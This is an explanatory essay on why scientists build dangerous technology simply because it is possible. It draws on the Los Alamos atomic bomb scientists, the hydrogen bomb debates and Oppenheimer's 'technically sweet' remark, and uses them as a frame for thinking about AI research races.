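# Why people build dangerous technology because it is possible, and what curiosity and prestige do in AI research races

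## What does it mean to build something merely because it is possible?

The heads of several frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly that the technology could lead to catastrophe, yet their companies continue to develop it. Most explanations cite fear that a less careful rival will build it first, money, careers, or a sincere belief that the benefits will outweigh the harm. An older explanation is that people who see how to do something difficult strongly want to do it, and want others to know that they did. On this view, curiosity and prestige can push a dangerous project further than any need for the finished product would.

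After the Second World War, physicists suspected that they had built things merely because they could. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, spoke of solutions so "technically sweet" that people pursue them before asking whether they should. Critics have since said much the same about space programmes, some experiments in biology and now AI.

To build something merely because it is possible is to build it without a purpose, meaning a use or need for the finished product that would justify building it. Enjoyment of the work and praise for it do not count as purposes. Pure cases are probably rare. A vaccine researcher who loves laboratory work may also want to prevent disease, and the finished vaccine does not show which motivated the research. It is therefore useful to ask whether the person would have carried on if the need had vanished,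 or if the problem had been dull.

### A person, a budget, or the whole of technology

"Because it was possible" can describe three different things. The first is an individual who works on a device without believing that anyone needs it. The second is an organisation, such as a ministry or a company, that pays for work it does not need. The third is technology as a whole, in the sense that if something can be built, someone eventually builds it.

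People conflate these claims, although each can be true without the others. An engineer may spend years absorbed in a missile-guidance problem and have no opinion on whether the missile is needed, while the ministry paying for the work has a definite use in mind. A government may finance a rocket to impress other governments and staff the project with people who mainly want a steady salary. Even without idle curiosity, everything feasible might get built if each device were useful to somebody. And a world full of curious engineers and governments that want prestige would still leave many feasible things unbuilt, because people would run out of time and money.

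The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a project. If individuals are drawn to it because the problem is interesting, an equally interesting problem elsewhere might lure them away. If organisations are paying for things they do not need, the way to intervene is through the budget. If somebody always builds whatever is feasible, both measures only delay it, and preparing for the technology is a better use of effort.

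### The technological imperative

The sweeping version is called the technological imperative. Writers use the term both for a prediction that whatever can be built will be built and for an attitude that whatever can be built ought to be. The slogan behind it has no clear author. A web essay on its history, McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done*, quotes the Canadian philosopher George Grant, who told a Toronto audience in 1965 that the American and Soviet space programmes had become ends in themselves and that nobody asked any longer whether they served human good. Grant said that what could be done must be done, and surely would be. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan was saying during the 1969 moon landing that if something can be done it *will* be done, and by 1974 he was saying that it *has to* be done. "Will" is a forecast that events could refute, while "must"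 and "has to" describe a pressure that people might feel and still resist.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation in California, subtitled his 1967 paper *The Triumph of Technology* "'can' implies 'ought'". The phrase reverses a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the reversed form, the fact that something can be done creates a duty to do it. Ozbekhan saw this as a problem in a civilisation that views technology as triumphant. He recommended normative planning, in which a society settles its norms first and then assesses what is feasible in their light. This remedy makes sense only if people can choose not to do what is feasible.

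Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who invented holography, is usually credited with the bluntest version of this idea, that what can be made will be made. He does not seem to have thought this was inevitable. *Inventing the Future* (1971), a notice of his book in the journal *Management Decision*, reported his view that humanity is largely free to choose how it shapes its environment. Gabor also wrote in 1970 that technology's most urgent problem was now to repair the damage done by the technology of yesterday, according to Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*.

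The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took the most extreme position. In *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977, he rejected every goal that people commonly assign to technology (happiness, growth, science, national grandeur). He argued that people produce such goals when asked for a justification, and that the work would go on without them: "Technology develops because it develops." In his account, specialists set the objectives in their own fields according to what they can almost do, not what people need. Each technician therefore extends the technology in a direction that is already set.

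Ellul's idea that purposes are only added to technical work later is a recognisable description of how research fields choose their next problem, but it is hard to test as a general law because he could explain away apparent counterexamples. In the 1950s France chose its own type of nuclear reactor to be independent of the United States, spent enormous sums on it, and gave it up in 1969 for the American approach. Ellul took this as proof that projects fail when politics overrides technology. But a political purpose also steered the technical work for about fifteen years, which fits poorly with his idea.

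In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used "technological imperative" differently, to mean that a society that has chosen a machine must then supply everything the machine needs. Cars require roads, fuel and repair shops, and each of those has its own requirements. This helps explain why large projects grow and are hard to stop, but not why anyone chose to start them, so the term has its more common meaning below.

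The main objection from history is that believers in the imperative look only at technologies that exist. They cite simultaneous invention, where several people in different places arrive at the same device, so that it seems it would have been built whatever any one of them did. But every such example is a device that somebody built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples of technologies that states abandoned or never built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and a Soviet committee ended an early computer network called OGAS. Maas thinks that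 any such list is too short, since unbuilt projects end up as footnotes or leave no record at all. When observers do know that a state turned down a powerful technology, they tend to conclude, wrongly, that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it.

Maas's list is good evidence against the idea that feasibility is enough, but weaker evidence that people hold back out of concern for others. Restraint, in the strict sense, means deciding, because of the dangers to others, not to build something feasible and attractive, or to stop building it. Many of his cases do not qualify. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned partly because of their cost, and electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol more masculine. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public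 pressure in only "a few cases", and he adds that several features that helped restraint in the past are weak or missing in AI.

When a technology is abandoned or never built, a defender of the technological imperative can also reply "not yet". Electric cars did come back, after about a century. But a forecast without a date can't be proven wrong, so a testable version has to name a technology and a period.

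The imperative to build what is possible may matter most as a belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who hold that technology may not drive history, but that influential people think it does, and that this belief has real consequences. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits points out that companies that depend on AI adoption have an obvious interest in that adoption seeming inevitable, so it matters who is making the claim. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a fixed fact of life until American school districts began to ban it. But those bans only limit use, and they came long after smartphones were built and sold, so they are weak evidence that anyone would have declined to build them.

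### Gold, ribbon and puzzle

*What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization* (Lam, 2010) describes individual scientists' motives with three terms borrowed from Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin: "gold" is financial reward, "ribbon" is reputation and the career that comes with it, and "puzzle" is the satisfaction of working something out. Ribbon depends on priority, which is recognition for being the first to discover or build something. In academic science, much of the gold follows from the ribbon, since salaries and grants tend to go to people whom their peers already admire. The economist Partha Dasgupta has called this arrangement a remarkable innovation because prestige costs so little to award.

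Lam interviewed 36 scientists at five leading British research universities, surveyed over 700 more, and asked those with links to industry why they had formed them. Research funding ranked highest, with 83% calling it important or very important. The figure was 59% for intellectual curiosity and 27% for personal income, which ranked last.

She then compared scientists who only collaborated with industry against those who had also patented, licensed or founded companies. Income distinguished the two groups better than any other motive, even though scientists had ranked it lowest. Curiosity did not measurably distinguish them, because both groups reported about the same amount. Asking people to rank their motives can therefore give the opposite answer from checking which motives go with their conduct.

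Lam's "puzzle" category includes both curiosity and the wish to apply and pass on knowledge. One professor in her study had started a company to find out whether a possible drug might help patients who had no other treatment. That is clearly a purpose, so only her item on curiosity bears directly on building things nobody needs. Her respondents were also an elite group, about a quarter of the people she wrote to replied, and she did not select them for doing dangerous work.

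A ministry or a company can seek money and prestige, but only the people inside it can enjoy solving a puzzle. If curiosity shapes what an organisation funds, it does so through those people, who choose which problems to propose and how hard to argue for them.

### Motives and justifications

A motive is what moves someone to act, while a justification is a reason they give other people, often afterwards. The two can coincide, but in some fields they plainly do not. For *Optimists at Heart*, a study of research on AI for games, Cook (2022) read every AI paper from a major 2021 games conference and noted the reasons given for the work: lower costs for developers, new business models and new capabilities. None of the papers mentioned personal interest. Yet when he asked authors what had motivated them, personal interest scored highest, at 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation scored lowest, at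 1.93.

Cook had only 27 replies and calls the figures anecdotal. His finding that the papers leave out personal motives is firmer, because he read all of them. The omission need not be dishonest, since a scientific paper has no customary place for "I have played this game for twenty years". But the reasons the papers did give were often weak. Many cited savings for developers, though Cook had never seen a game AI paper back up the claim that automation saves time or money.

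People can also overstate their curiosity and understate their interest in money. When Lam asked about money in her interviews, scientists with more traditional academic values joked about school fees and mortgages, and several attributed their interest in it to their wives. Because academics respect curiosity as a motive but not greed, someone who admits to being carried away by a beautiful problem may be naming the more flattering of two real motives.

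A justification offered after a project has begun can still be true, because people do start things out of curiosity and later find real uses for them. The builders' motives, good or bad, don't determine whether a project is worthwhile or safe.

### What would count as evidence

Since people's accounts of themselves bend in both directions, conduct is the better guide. Four kinds of observation are particularly useful.

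- **Work that continues after its purpose has gone.** If a team builds a weapon against a particular enemy and the enemy surrenders, those who were there only for that reason should leave, or at least ask whether to. Carrying on points to some other motive, though not necessarily to curiosity. Salaries, habit, loyalty to colleagues and a newly adopted purpose all keep people at their desks.
- **Choices by people who know the danger.** Ignorance is the dullest explanation of reckless work, and these cases rule it out. They do not rule out a sincere judgement that the benefits are larger, or a belief that somebody else would build the thing anyway.
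- **Gaps between stated reasons and conduct.** A stated reason implies that its holder would act differently if circumstances changed. Someone who builds only because a rival is ahead should slow down on learning that the rival has stopped. If they speed up, the rival was probably not the whole reason.
- **Feasible projects left alone.** These show where the pull of possibility gives way, and to what. The hard part is establishing that the project really was feasible and attractive at the time, and that danger, rather than cost or office politics, decided the matter.

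No single case is likely to isolate curiosity from other motives. The best cases change one factor while the rest stay roughly the same, as when a project loses its purpose but its staff keep their salaries and colleagues.

By this standard, a famous scientist's remark is weak evidence. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "technological possibilities are irresistible to man". Jacques Soustelle, a French anthropologist and politician, said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. Both remarks are generalizations about humanity or history, so they don't show what any particular person would have done in different circumstances. People repeat them because they are striking, and a colleague who felt the same attraction but turned the work down is much less likely to have left a line that anyone quotes. Such remarks can also excuse the speaker, because people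 can't be blamed for doing something they were unable to resist. A remark is stronger evidence when the speaker made it at the time, to their own disadvantage, and when surviving records show what they decided before and after the attractive solution appeared.

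## Did the atomic bomb scientists stop when their reason for building it disappeared?

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American and British atomic bomb programme that General Leslie Groves ran for the US Army. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The laboratory lost that original purpose in 1944 and 1945, when Germany turned out to have no serious bomb project and then surrendered. The staff still had their salaries, their colleagues and an unsolved technical problem.

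One scientist left. The others moved to a six-day week.

### Who knew that there was no German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Many of those who felt it were refugees from Nazi rule, such as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum helped start British work on the bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. Meanwhile, the Germans were deciding that a bomb was too big a job for a country at war and that the Americans were unlikely to manage it either.

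The Allies found this out gradually. Wellerstein's reconstruction gives roughly this order:

| Date | Who | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German programme was going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves | The British were probably right, but he could not rely on it |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, Secretary of War | The race with Germany was in the past (in February he had told congressmen that it was probably still on) |
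| Late November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of Alsos | Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | The danger was over |

Alsos was an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies into Europe to seize German nuclear documents, equipment and scientists. Goudsmit's team read captured papers, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. Even then, Groves would not rule out a German bomb until the Allies had captured the German materials and staff. Wellerstein thinks this doubt was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so frightening that even a remote chance of one could justify almost anything.

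Most people at Los Alamos did not see these reports. Wellerstein believes that by the end of 1944 even the scientists there had realised that Germany would not be the target, but nobody can say how many knew or how certain they were. The safest date for the loss of the original purpose is 8 May 1945, because everyone would have known that Germany had surrendered.

### The one who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived in January 1944 to join the British team under James Chadwick. He had agonised over the bomb since 1939, and the only justification he had found was that the threat of retaliation might stop Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Talks with the Danish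 physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race, added to his unease. The size of the American effort also troubled him, because he doubted that Germany could match it in the middle of a war.

News from Chadwick that the Germans were not working on a bomb settled the matter for Rotblat. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he dated this news to October 1944. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date because Alsos had not yet reported, and The New York Review of Books later traced the news to evidence that Alsos found in Strasbourg. Rotblat was sure of October, and he may well have been right, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion almost a year earlier and Chadwick tended to hear such news before others did.

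Security officers then showed Chadwick a file alleging that Rotblat meant to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that their agents had made up some of the file's dates and conversations, but the officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He gave them a partly true reason, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

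Historians know of no scientist besides Rotblat who left Los Alamos on moral grounds. Both his conscience and his circumstances were unusual. He answered to Chadwick, not to Oppenheimer, and had always intended to return to Poland. He also felt especially responsible because he had proposed the work in Liverpool himself. An American physicist in mid-career would probably have found it harder to leave.

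Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason others had stayed was scientific curiosity, a strong urge to find out whether the theoretical predictions would come true. These scientists thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that saying so would hurt their careers.

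Rotblat applied this list only to scientists with a social conscience, whom he called a minority, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole laboratory. The majority, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide what to do with their work. He gave no numbers for either group. He could not discuss the matter after he said he was leaving, when asking people mattered most, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long afterwards. His ranking is an informed impression, and it puts curiosity first only for the minority.

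### The ones who stayed

Richard Feynman joined the bomb project in his twenties because he thought that if the Americans could build a bomb, the Germans could too. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the transcript of a 1981 BBC interview, he said that he then worked so hard he forgot why he had started. When Germany lost, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. He did not claim that a new reason had persuaded him to continue, or that he could not resist the physics.

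Robert Oppenheimer's brother Frank was also a physicist at Los Alamos. In the documentary *Day After Trinity*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he says that most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist, but that "nobody slowed up one little bit" when Germany surrendered. He says they kept going because the machinery had trapped them and they were anxious to make the bomb work, not because they understood what it would mean for Japan.

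The physicist Robert Wilson, who led the research division, had been a pacifist before the war. In the same film, he says he would like to think he could have walked away when Germany fell, and he can't understand why he didn't. He says leaving was "not in the air" and that he and his colleagues were like automatons following a programme. He knew of nobody who had suggested leaving.

Yet Wilson had called a meeting on whether to continue. He named it "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", the gadget being the bomb. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it, then came and dominated the discussion. In the film Wilson remembers thirty to fifty people attending, while in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* (1982) he remembers perhaps twenty and places the meeting between January and April 1945. Governments were about to found the United Nations, and Oppenheimer argued that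 they should know about the atomic bomb before they did. He also argued that the military might keep it secret after the war if nobody demonstrated it first. In both accounts, the group decided that the right thing was to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as possible.

In the 1982 interview Wilson called this a "rationalization", but it gave the project a purpose with a deadline. The United Nations' founding conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, and delegates signed the charter on 26 June. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place on 16 July. The new purpose had largely expired before the bomb was ready, and Wilson does not mention anyone calling a second meeting.

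Wilson's memoir of the period, *A Reluctant Division Leader*, does not mention the meeting and makes the work sound enjoyable. He says he refused to run the division until the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi promised to discuss physics with him every week. "Everyone has his price", he writes. In March 1945, around the time he remembers questioning the whole project, his division took on the nuclear measurements for the Trinity test and "pitched in with gusto". By the time of the test they were all "hysterically busy".

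### Curiosity or momentum?

All of these are recollections from decades later, by people who knew what had happened at Hiroshima. Edward Teller, who later became the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, gave his reasons before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American project, had asked him to support a petition against using the bomb without warning. Teller refused in early July 1945, in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and he did not claim to have acted out of duty. "I worked because the problems interested me", he wrote, and he would have felt it "a great restraint" not to go ahead.

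Teller's letter is the best single piece of evidence for curiosity as a motive at Los Alamos, because he wrote it at the time, privately and to his own discredit, but it is only one man's letter. Published transcriptions also differ on a crucial word. In some, Teller says he would "quit" working if Szilard's moral objections convinced him, and in others he says he would "keep" working. "Quit" makes more sense, since he had just said that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.

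Teller's later accounts show why memoirs should be read with caution. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes his memoirs, written some fifty years later, in which he says that he no longer agrees with the person who wrote the letter. He says that releasing the bomb had been "our job as scientists", and that this became clearer to him when he learned of Soviet progress. He also sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, although in 1945 he had told Szilard that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to make the public understand it. Teller came to remember an interest as a duty, whereas Feynman's account became more self-reproachful, so no single correction fits everyone's recollections.

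In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer discussed motives for building the bomb in a farewell speech to the laboratory's scientists, published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed fear of an enemy bomb, curiosity, a sense of adventure and the political argument that the world ought to know what was possible. He believed all of these were true and had probably given them all himself. But he ultimately called the work an "organic necessity" and said that no scientist can hold back from such a thing. He also warned that people's explanations of their motives may be inadequate. That warning applies to his own conclusion, which conveniently excused everyone in the room. Rotblat's decision to stop contradicts the claim that no scientist can hold back.

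When Rotblat explained in 1985 why the scientists had continued, he put curiosity first. In his 2001 Physics Today article, *The Early Days of Pugwash*, he attributed the continued pace largely to "inertia", because scientists who had come so far were eager to see the conclusion. These motives overlap, but a purely curious physicist would be satisfied to learn that the bomb did not work, provided that the reason was clear, while someone who had spent years on it would want it to work. Frank Oppenheimer's phrase about being anxious to get the thing to go sounds more like that wish for success, and so does Wilson's memory that he and his colleagues "exulted" after Trinity. Curiosity may have attracted them to the problem, but by 1945 the wish to finish seems to have been at least as strong.

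### Japan and the need to go on

The most serious rival explanation is that the purpose never disappeared. The United States was still fighting Japan, and those in charge had long considered Japan as a target. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites minutes from May 1943 in which the project's Military Policy Committee favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. One reason was that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration".

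Groves recorded a conversation on 27 March 1945, six weeks before Germany surrendered, in which the undersecretary of war asked him whether anyone was hesitant to use the bomb. Groves said he had heard of nobody, and that backing out would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but that they would still need to go ahead.

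The document is useful because Groves wrote it for the files at the time, when he had no need to impress later readers. It shows that the officials could continue the project without the race. Reputation was one of their motives, though more from fear of disgrace than a wish for glory. They had spent a fortune in secret, and an unused bomb would have been hard to explain. However, the document gives Groves's reasons, and he was not doing the physics.

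The evidence on whether Japan gave the scientists a reason to continue is mixed. Japan was not why they joined. *Always the Target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), reports that Rotblat said the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb and had no idea that theirs would be used against Japan. The war with Japan could still have become a reason to stay. Rotblat's list includes people who hoped to shorten the war, and Françoise Ulam, who was at Los Alamos with her husband, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, remembered wanting the test to succeed because it would help to end the fighting. But Feynman said that he never thought about it, Frank Oppenheimer denied that it was the reason, and the argument that settled Wilson's meeting was about the United Nations.

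If the scientists had thought it over and decided to continue because of Japan instead of Germany, we would expect them to remember it. Several of the best-known witnesses remember not thinking it over. The war with Japan probably did keep some people at work, and it gave the rest a good answer if anyone asked why they continued, but it doesn't explain why so few of them asked whether they should.

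### Secrecy and obedience

Secrecy explains part of the silence. It kept the intelligence about Germany from most of the staff, and it hid Rotblat's reasons for leaving so well that decades later Wilson said he knew of nobody who had left. Dissent could also be dangerous. Groves (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, wrote to Britain for information about Szilard, whose cooperation on security he considered less than wholehearted. But secrecy can't explain what happened after 8 May, when everyone knew Germany had surrendered.

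It is hard to believe that the scientists kept building the bomb only because the army told them to, since some of them readily defied it over small matters. When Oppenheimer warned that Wilson's meeting would get him into trouble with army intelligence, Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to attend. Wilson and a colleague also tormented the laboratory's security officer for fun. Feynman used to sign in at the gate, slip out through a hole in the fence and sign in again to confuse the guards.

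### Chicago had finished its work

Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was part of the same project and followed the same army rules. Its scientists had worked on the reactors that produced plutonium, and Byers writes that they had largely solved their main problems while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble the bombs. They began to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. The younger ones organised seminars despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

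On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group advising the government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), without prior warning. Ten days later a Chicago committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, submitted a report that Eugene Rabinowitch had mostly written. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Compton played down the report in a note he forwarded with it. Within days a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton himself, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

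In July Szilard circulated *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), which began by saying that until recently the signers had had to reckon with an atomic attack on the United States. A later version, which about sixty other Chicago scientists signed, stated explicitly that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. Feynman never got round to reconsidering the work in this way.

This opposition was limited, however. *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that people have wrongly read both the report and the petitions as absolute opposition to using the bomb, when the scientists objected only under certain conditions. The Chicago scientists also weren't refusing to build anything. Their own part was nearly done, so they could question the use of the bomb without abandoning a problem they were working on.

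Character accounts for some of the difference between the laboratories. Szilard had been pressing for a demonstration since 1942, when he had plenty of other things to do. Franck had worked on Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, and McGowan connects that experience with his later sense of responsibility. But Compton also worked in Chicago and disagreed with both of them, while Los Alamos had people who sympathised with the idea of a demonstration, such as Wilson. He visited Chicago about once a month as a courier, heard the talk of a demonstration and agreed with it, but went back to preparing the test. By his own account, he had no chance to stop and think.

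The staff of Los Alamos also changed once the bombs were finished. By November 1945 they had formed an association, and Oppenheimer spoke to them as a "fellow worrier". They were largely the same people but no longer had a deadline, so workload explains the change better than temperament does. The contrast with Chicago may also look sharper in hindsight than it was. Eilbert, in a University of Chicago thesis, studies how later histories came to portray the Chicago laboratory as uniquely likely to produce dissent.

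The Chicago scientists had more time to think than those at Los Alamos, but they had also seen their reactors work, which satisfied their curiosity about that problem. At Los Alamos, nobody yet knew whether the plutonium bomb would explode. Free time and satisfied curiosity arrived together in both places, first in Chicago and then at Los Alamos, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two groups.

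The Los Alamos scientists began debating the bomb's use too late to affect the decision. In Rotblat's account, those driven by curiosity had wanted to wait until after the test to join the debate. The test took place more than six weeks after the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb, and three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

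## Why did scientists who condemned the hydrogen bomb later help to build it?

Unlike the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb divided scientists before anyone knew how to make one. It fuses light atoms and can release a thousand times as much energy as an atomic bomb. In October 1949, the US government's senior scientific advisers on atomic weapons recommended against an all-out effort to develop it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil, but both later worked on it.

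In 1954, Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the advisers, explained the change by saying that the design had become "technically sweet". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used to borrow that phrase to explain his own work. The records of the hydrogen bomb cover twelve years, so we can check whether opinions changed when the design improved or when something else happened.

### Changing sides

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses letters, minutes and diaries to follow the scientists from 1942 to 1954. Edward Teller wanted the weapon throughout, but most of the other main participants changed sides at least once. The paper rejects the usual story that the scientists were split into two fixed camps.

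During the war, the hydrogen bomb looked harder and more interesting to build than the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that in 1942 he and his colleagues expected the atomic bomb to be so simple that they could focus mainly on the hydrogen bomb. In 1944 Oppenheimer and Fermi both recommended pursuing the hydrogen bomb after the war, and Galison and Bernstein found no moral objection from anyone at Los Alamos. In June 1945 a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) listed the hydrogen bomb first among the projects they proposed.

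The bombing of Hiroshima turned the panel against the hydrogen bomb. In August 1945 it reported that the technical prospects were "quite favorable", but in September it advised against building the weapon. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster the bomb would cause. After American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on international control of atomic energy at the end of 1946, Fermi began to press for the work again, and Oppenheimer reluctantly went along.

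| | By mid-1945 | Autumn 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | Late 1949 | After Truman's order of January 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviet Union also gave it up | Worked on it |
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Advised on it and supported the 1951 design |
| Compton | For | Against | For | For | For |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Little interest | For | For |

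The reversals up to 1949 followed events in world politics, and no technical breakthrough accompanied any of them. In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos concluded that a hydrogen bomb would probably work, yet Teller later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of about eleven months. This was hardly restraint, since Los Alamos was short of staff and the country had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946, but a fascinating and apparently feasible weapon still received little work for years.

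### The report of 30 October 1949

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, and Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez began campaigning for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its advisers what to do. Eight of the nine met in Washington. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

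The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to work harder on battlefield versions, but no member would endorse a high-priority hydrogen bomb programme. The members explained that once someone worked out how to ignite the fuel, only the means of delivery would limit the size of the bomb, which might devastate hundreds of square miles. Nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so its use would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

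The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that nobody should ever produce the bomb. They argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one, and that the United States could set an example of limiting war by giving up the hydrogen bomb. In a minority annex, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. They condemned the bomb in stronger language than the majority did, but left open what to do if the Soviet Union refused.

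Some of these convictions were very new. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote in his diary on the Saturday that Fermi thought one had to explore the weapon "and do it", and that whether to use it was a separate decision. Fermi signed the minority annex the next day. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it, and that "we have always known it had to be done". He later said that Conant's firmness had influenced him, and suggested that it had been a mistake to go along with him. When Oppenheimer supported the bomb in 1951, he was partly returning to a view he had held shortly before he signed the report.

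### From a bad design to a good one

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. He announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and kept the programme secret.

In 1950 nobody yet knew how to make the weapon. Calculations that year by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction would die out. The existing design also needed a large amount of a scarce material that only reactors could supply. In November the commission's new chairman told a congressional committee that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic bombs. Teller had little to offer the advisers except determination, and Ulam remembered that the bad news once drove Teller to tears.

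In early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different way to use an atomic explosion to set off the fusion fuel. Their idea removed many of the known obstacles and made the bomb much cheaper. Until then the project had been a gamble, and the experts couldn't tell which further work would help. Now they had a definite programme to calculate, build and test. According to Teller, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach at a meeting in Princeton that June. Oppenheimer's committee soon thought it could lead to a test within a year. The United States exploded the first full-scale device, which was the size of a house, in the Pacific in the autumn of 1952.

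### What Oppenheimer said was sweet

Oppenheimer used the phrase while defending himself at a closed hearing in April and May 1954. The commission had suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a three-man board was examining his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints about a quarter of the transcript, including both of his "sweet" remarks.

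He made the first on 13 April, while his own lawyer was questioning him about the 1949 report. He said he found it hard to imagine that its tone would have been the same if the committee had known then what it knew by early 1951. In his judgement, if something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and you argue about its use only after you have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He also told the board that other committee members might disagree.

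The second came on 16 April, when the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked whether Oppenheimer's worries had grown as the weapon became more practicable. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was true. The 1949 programme, he said, was a "tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so you could argue that you did not want the bomb even if you could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and the only problem left was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the bomb.

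Both remarks should be treated with some caution, because they helped his case and he made them three years after the event. His accusers thought he had obstructed the bomb, perhaps out of disloyalty, but an adviser who dislikes a bad design and welcomes a good one is only doing his job. Still, the remarks shouldn't be dismissed completely, since they did little for his reputation as a man of conscience.

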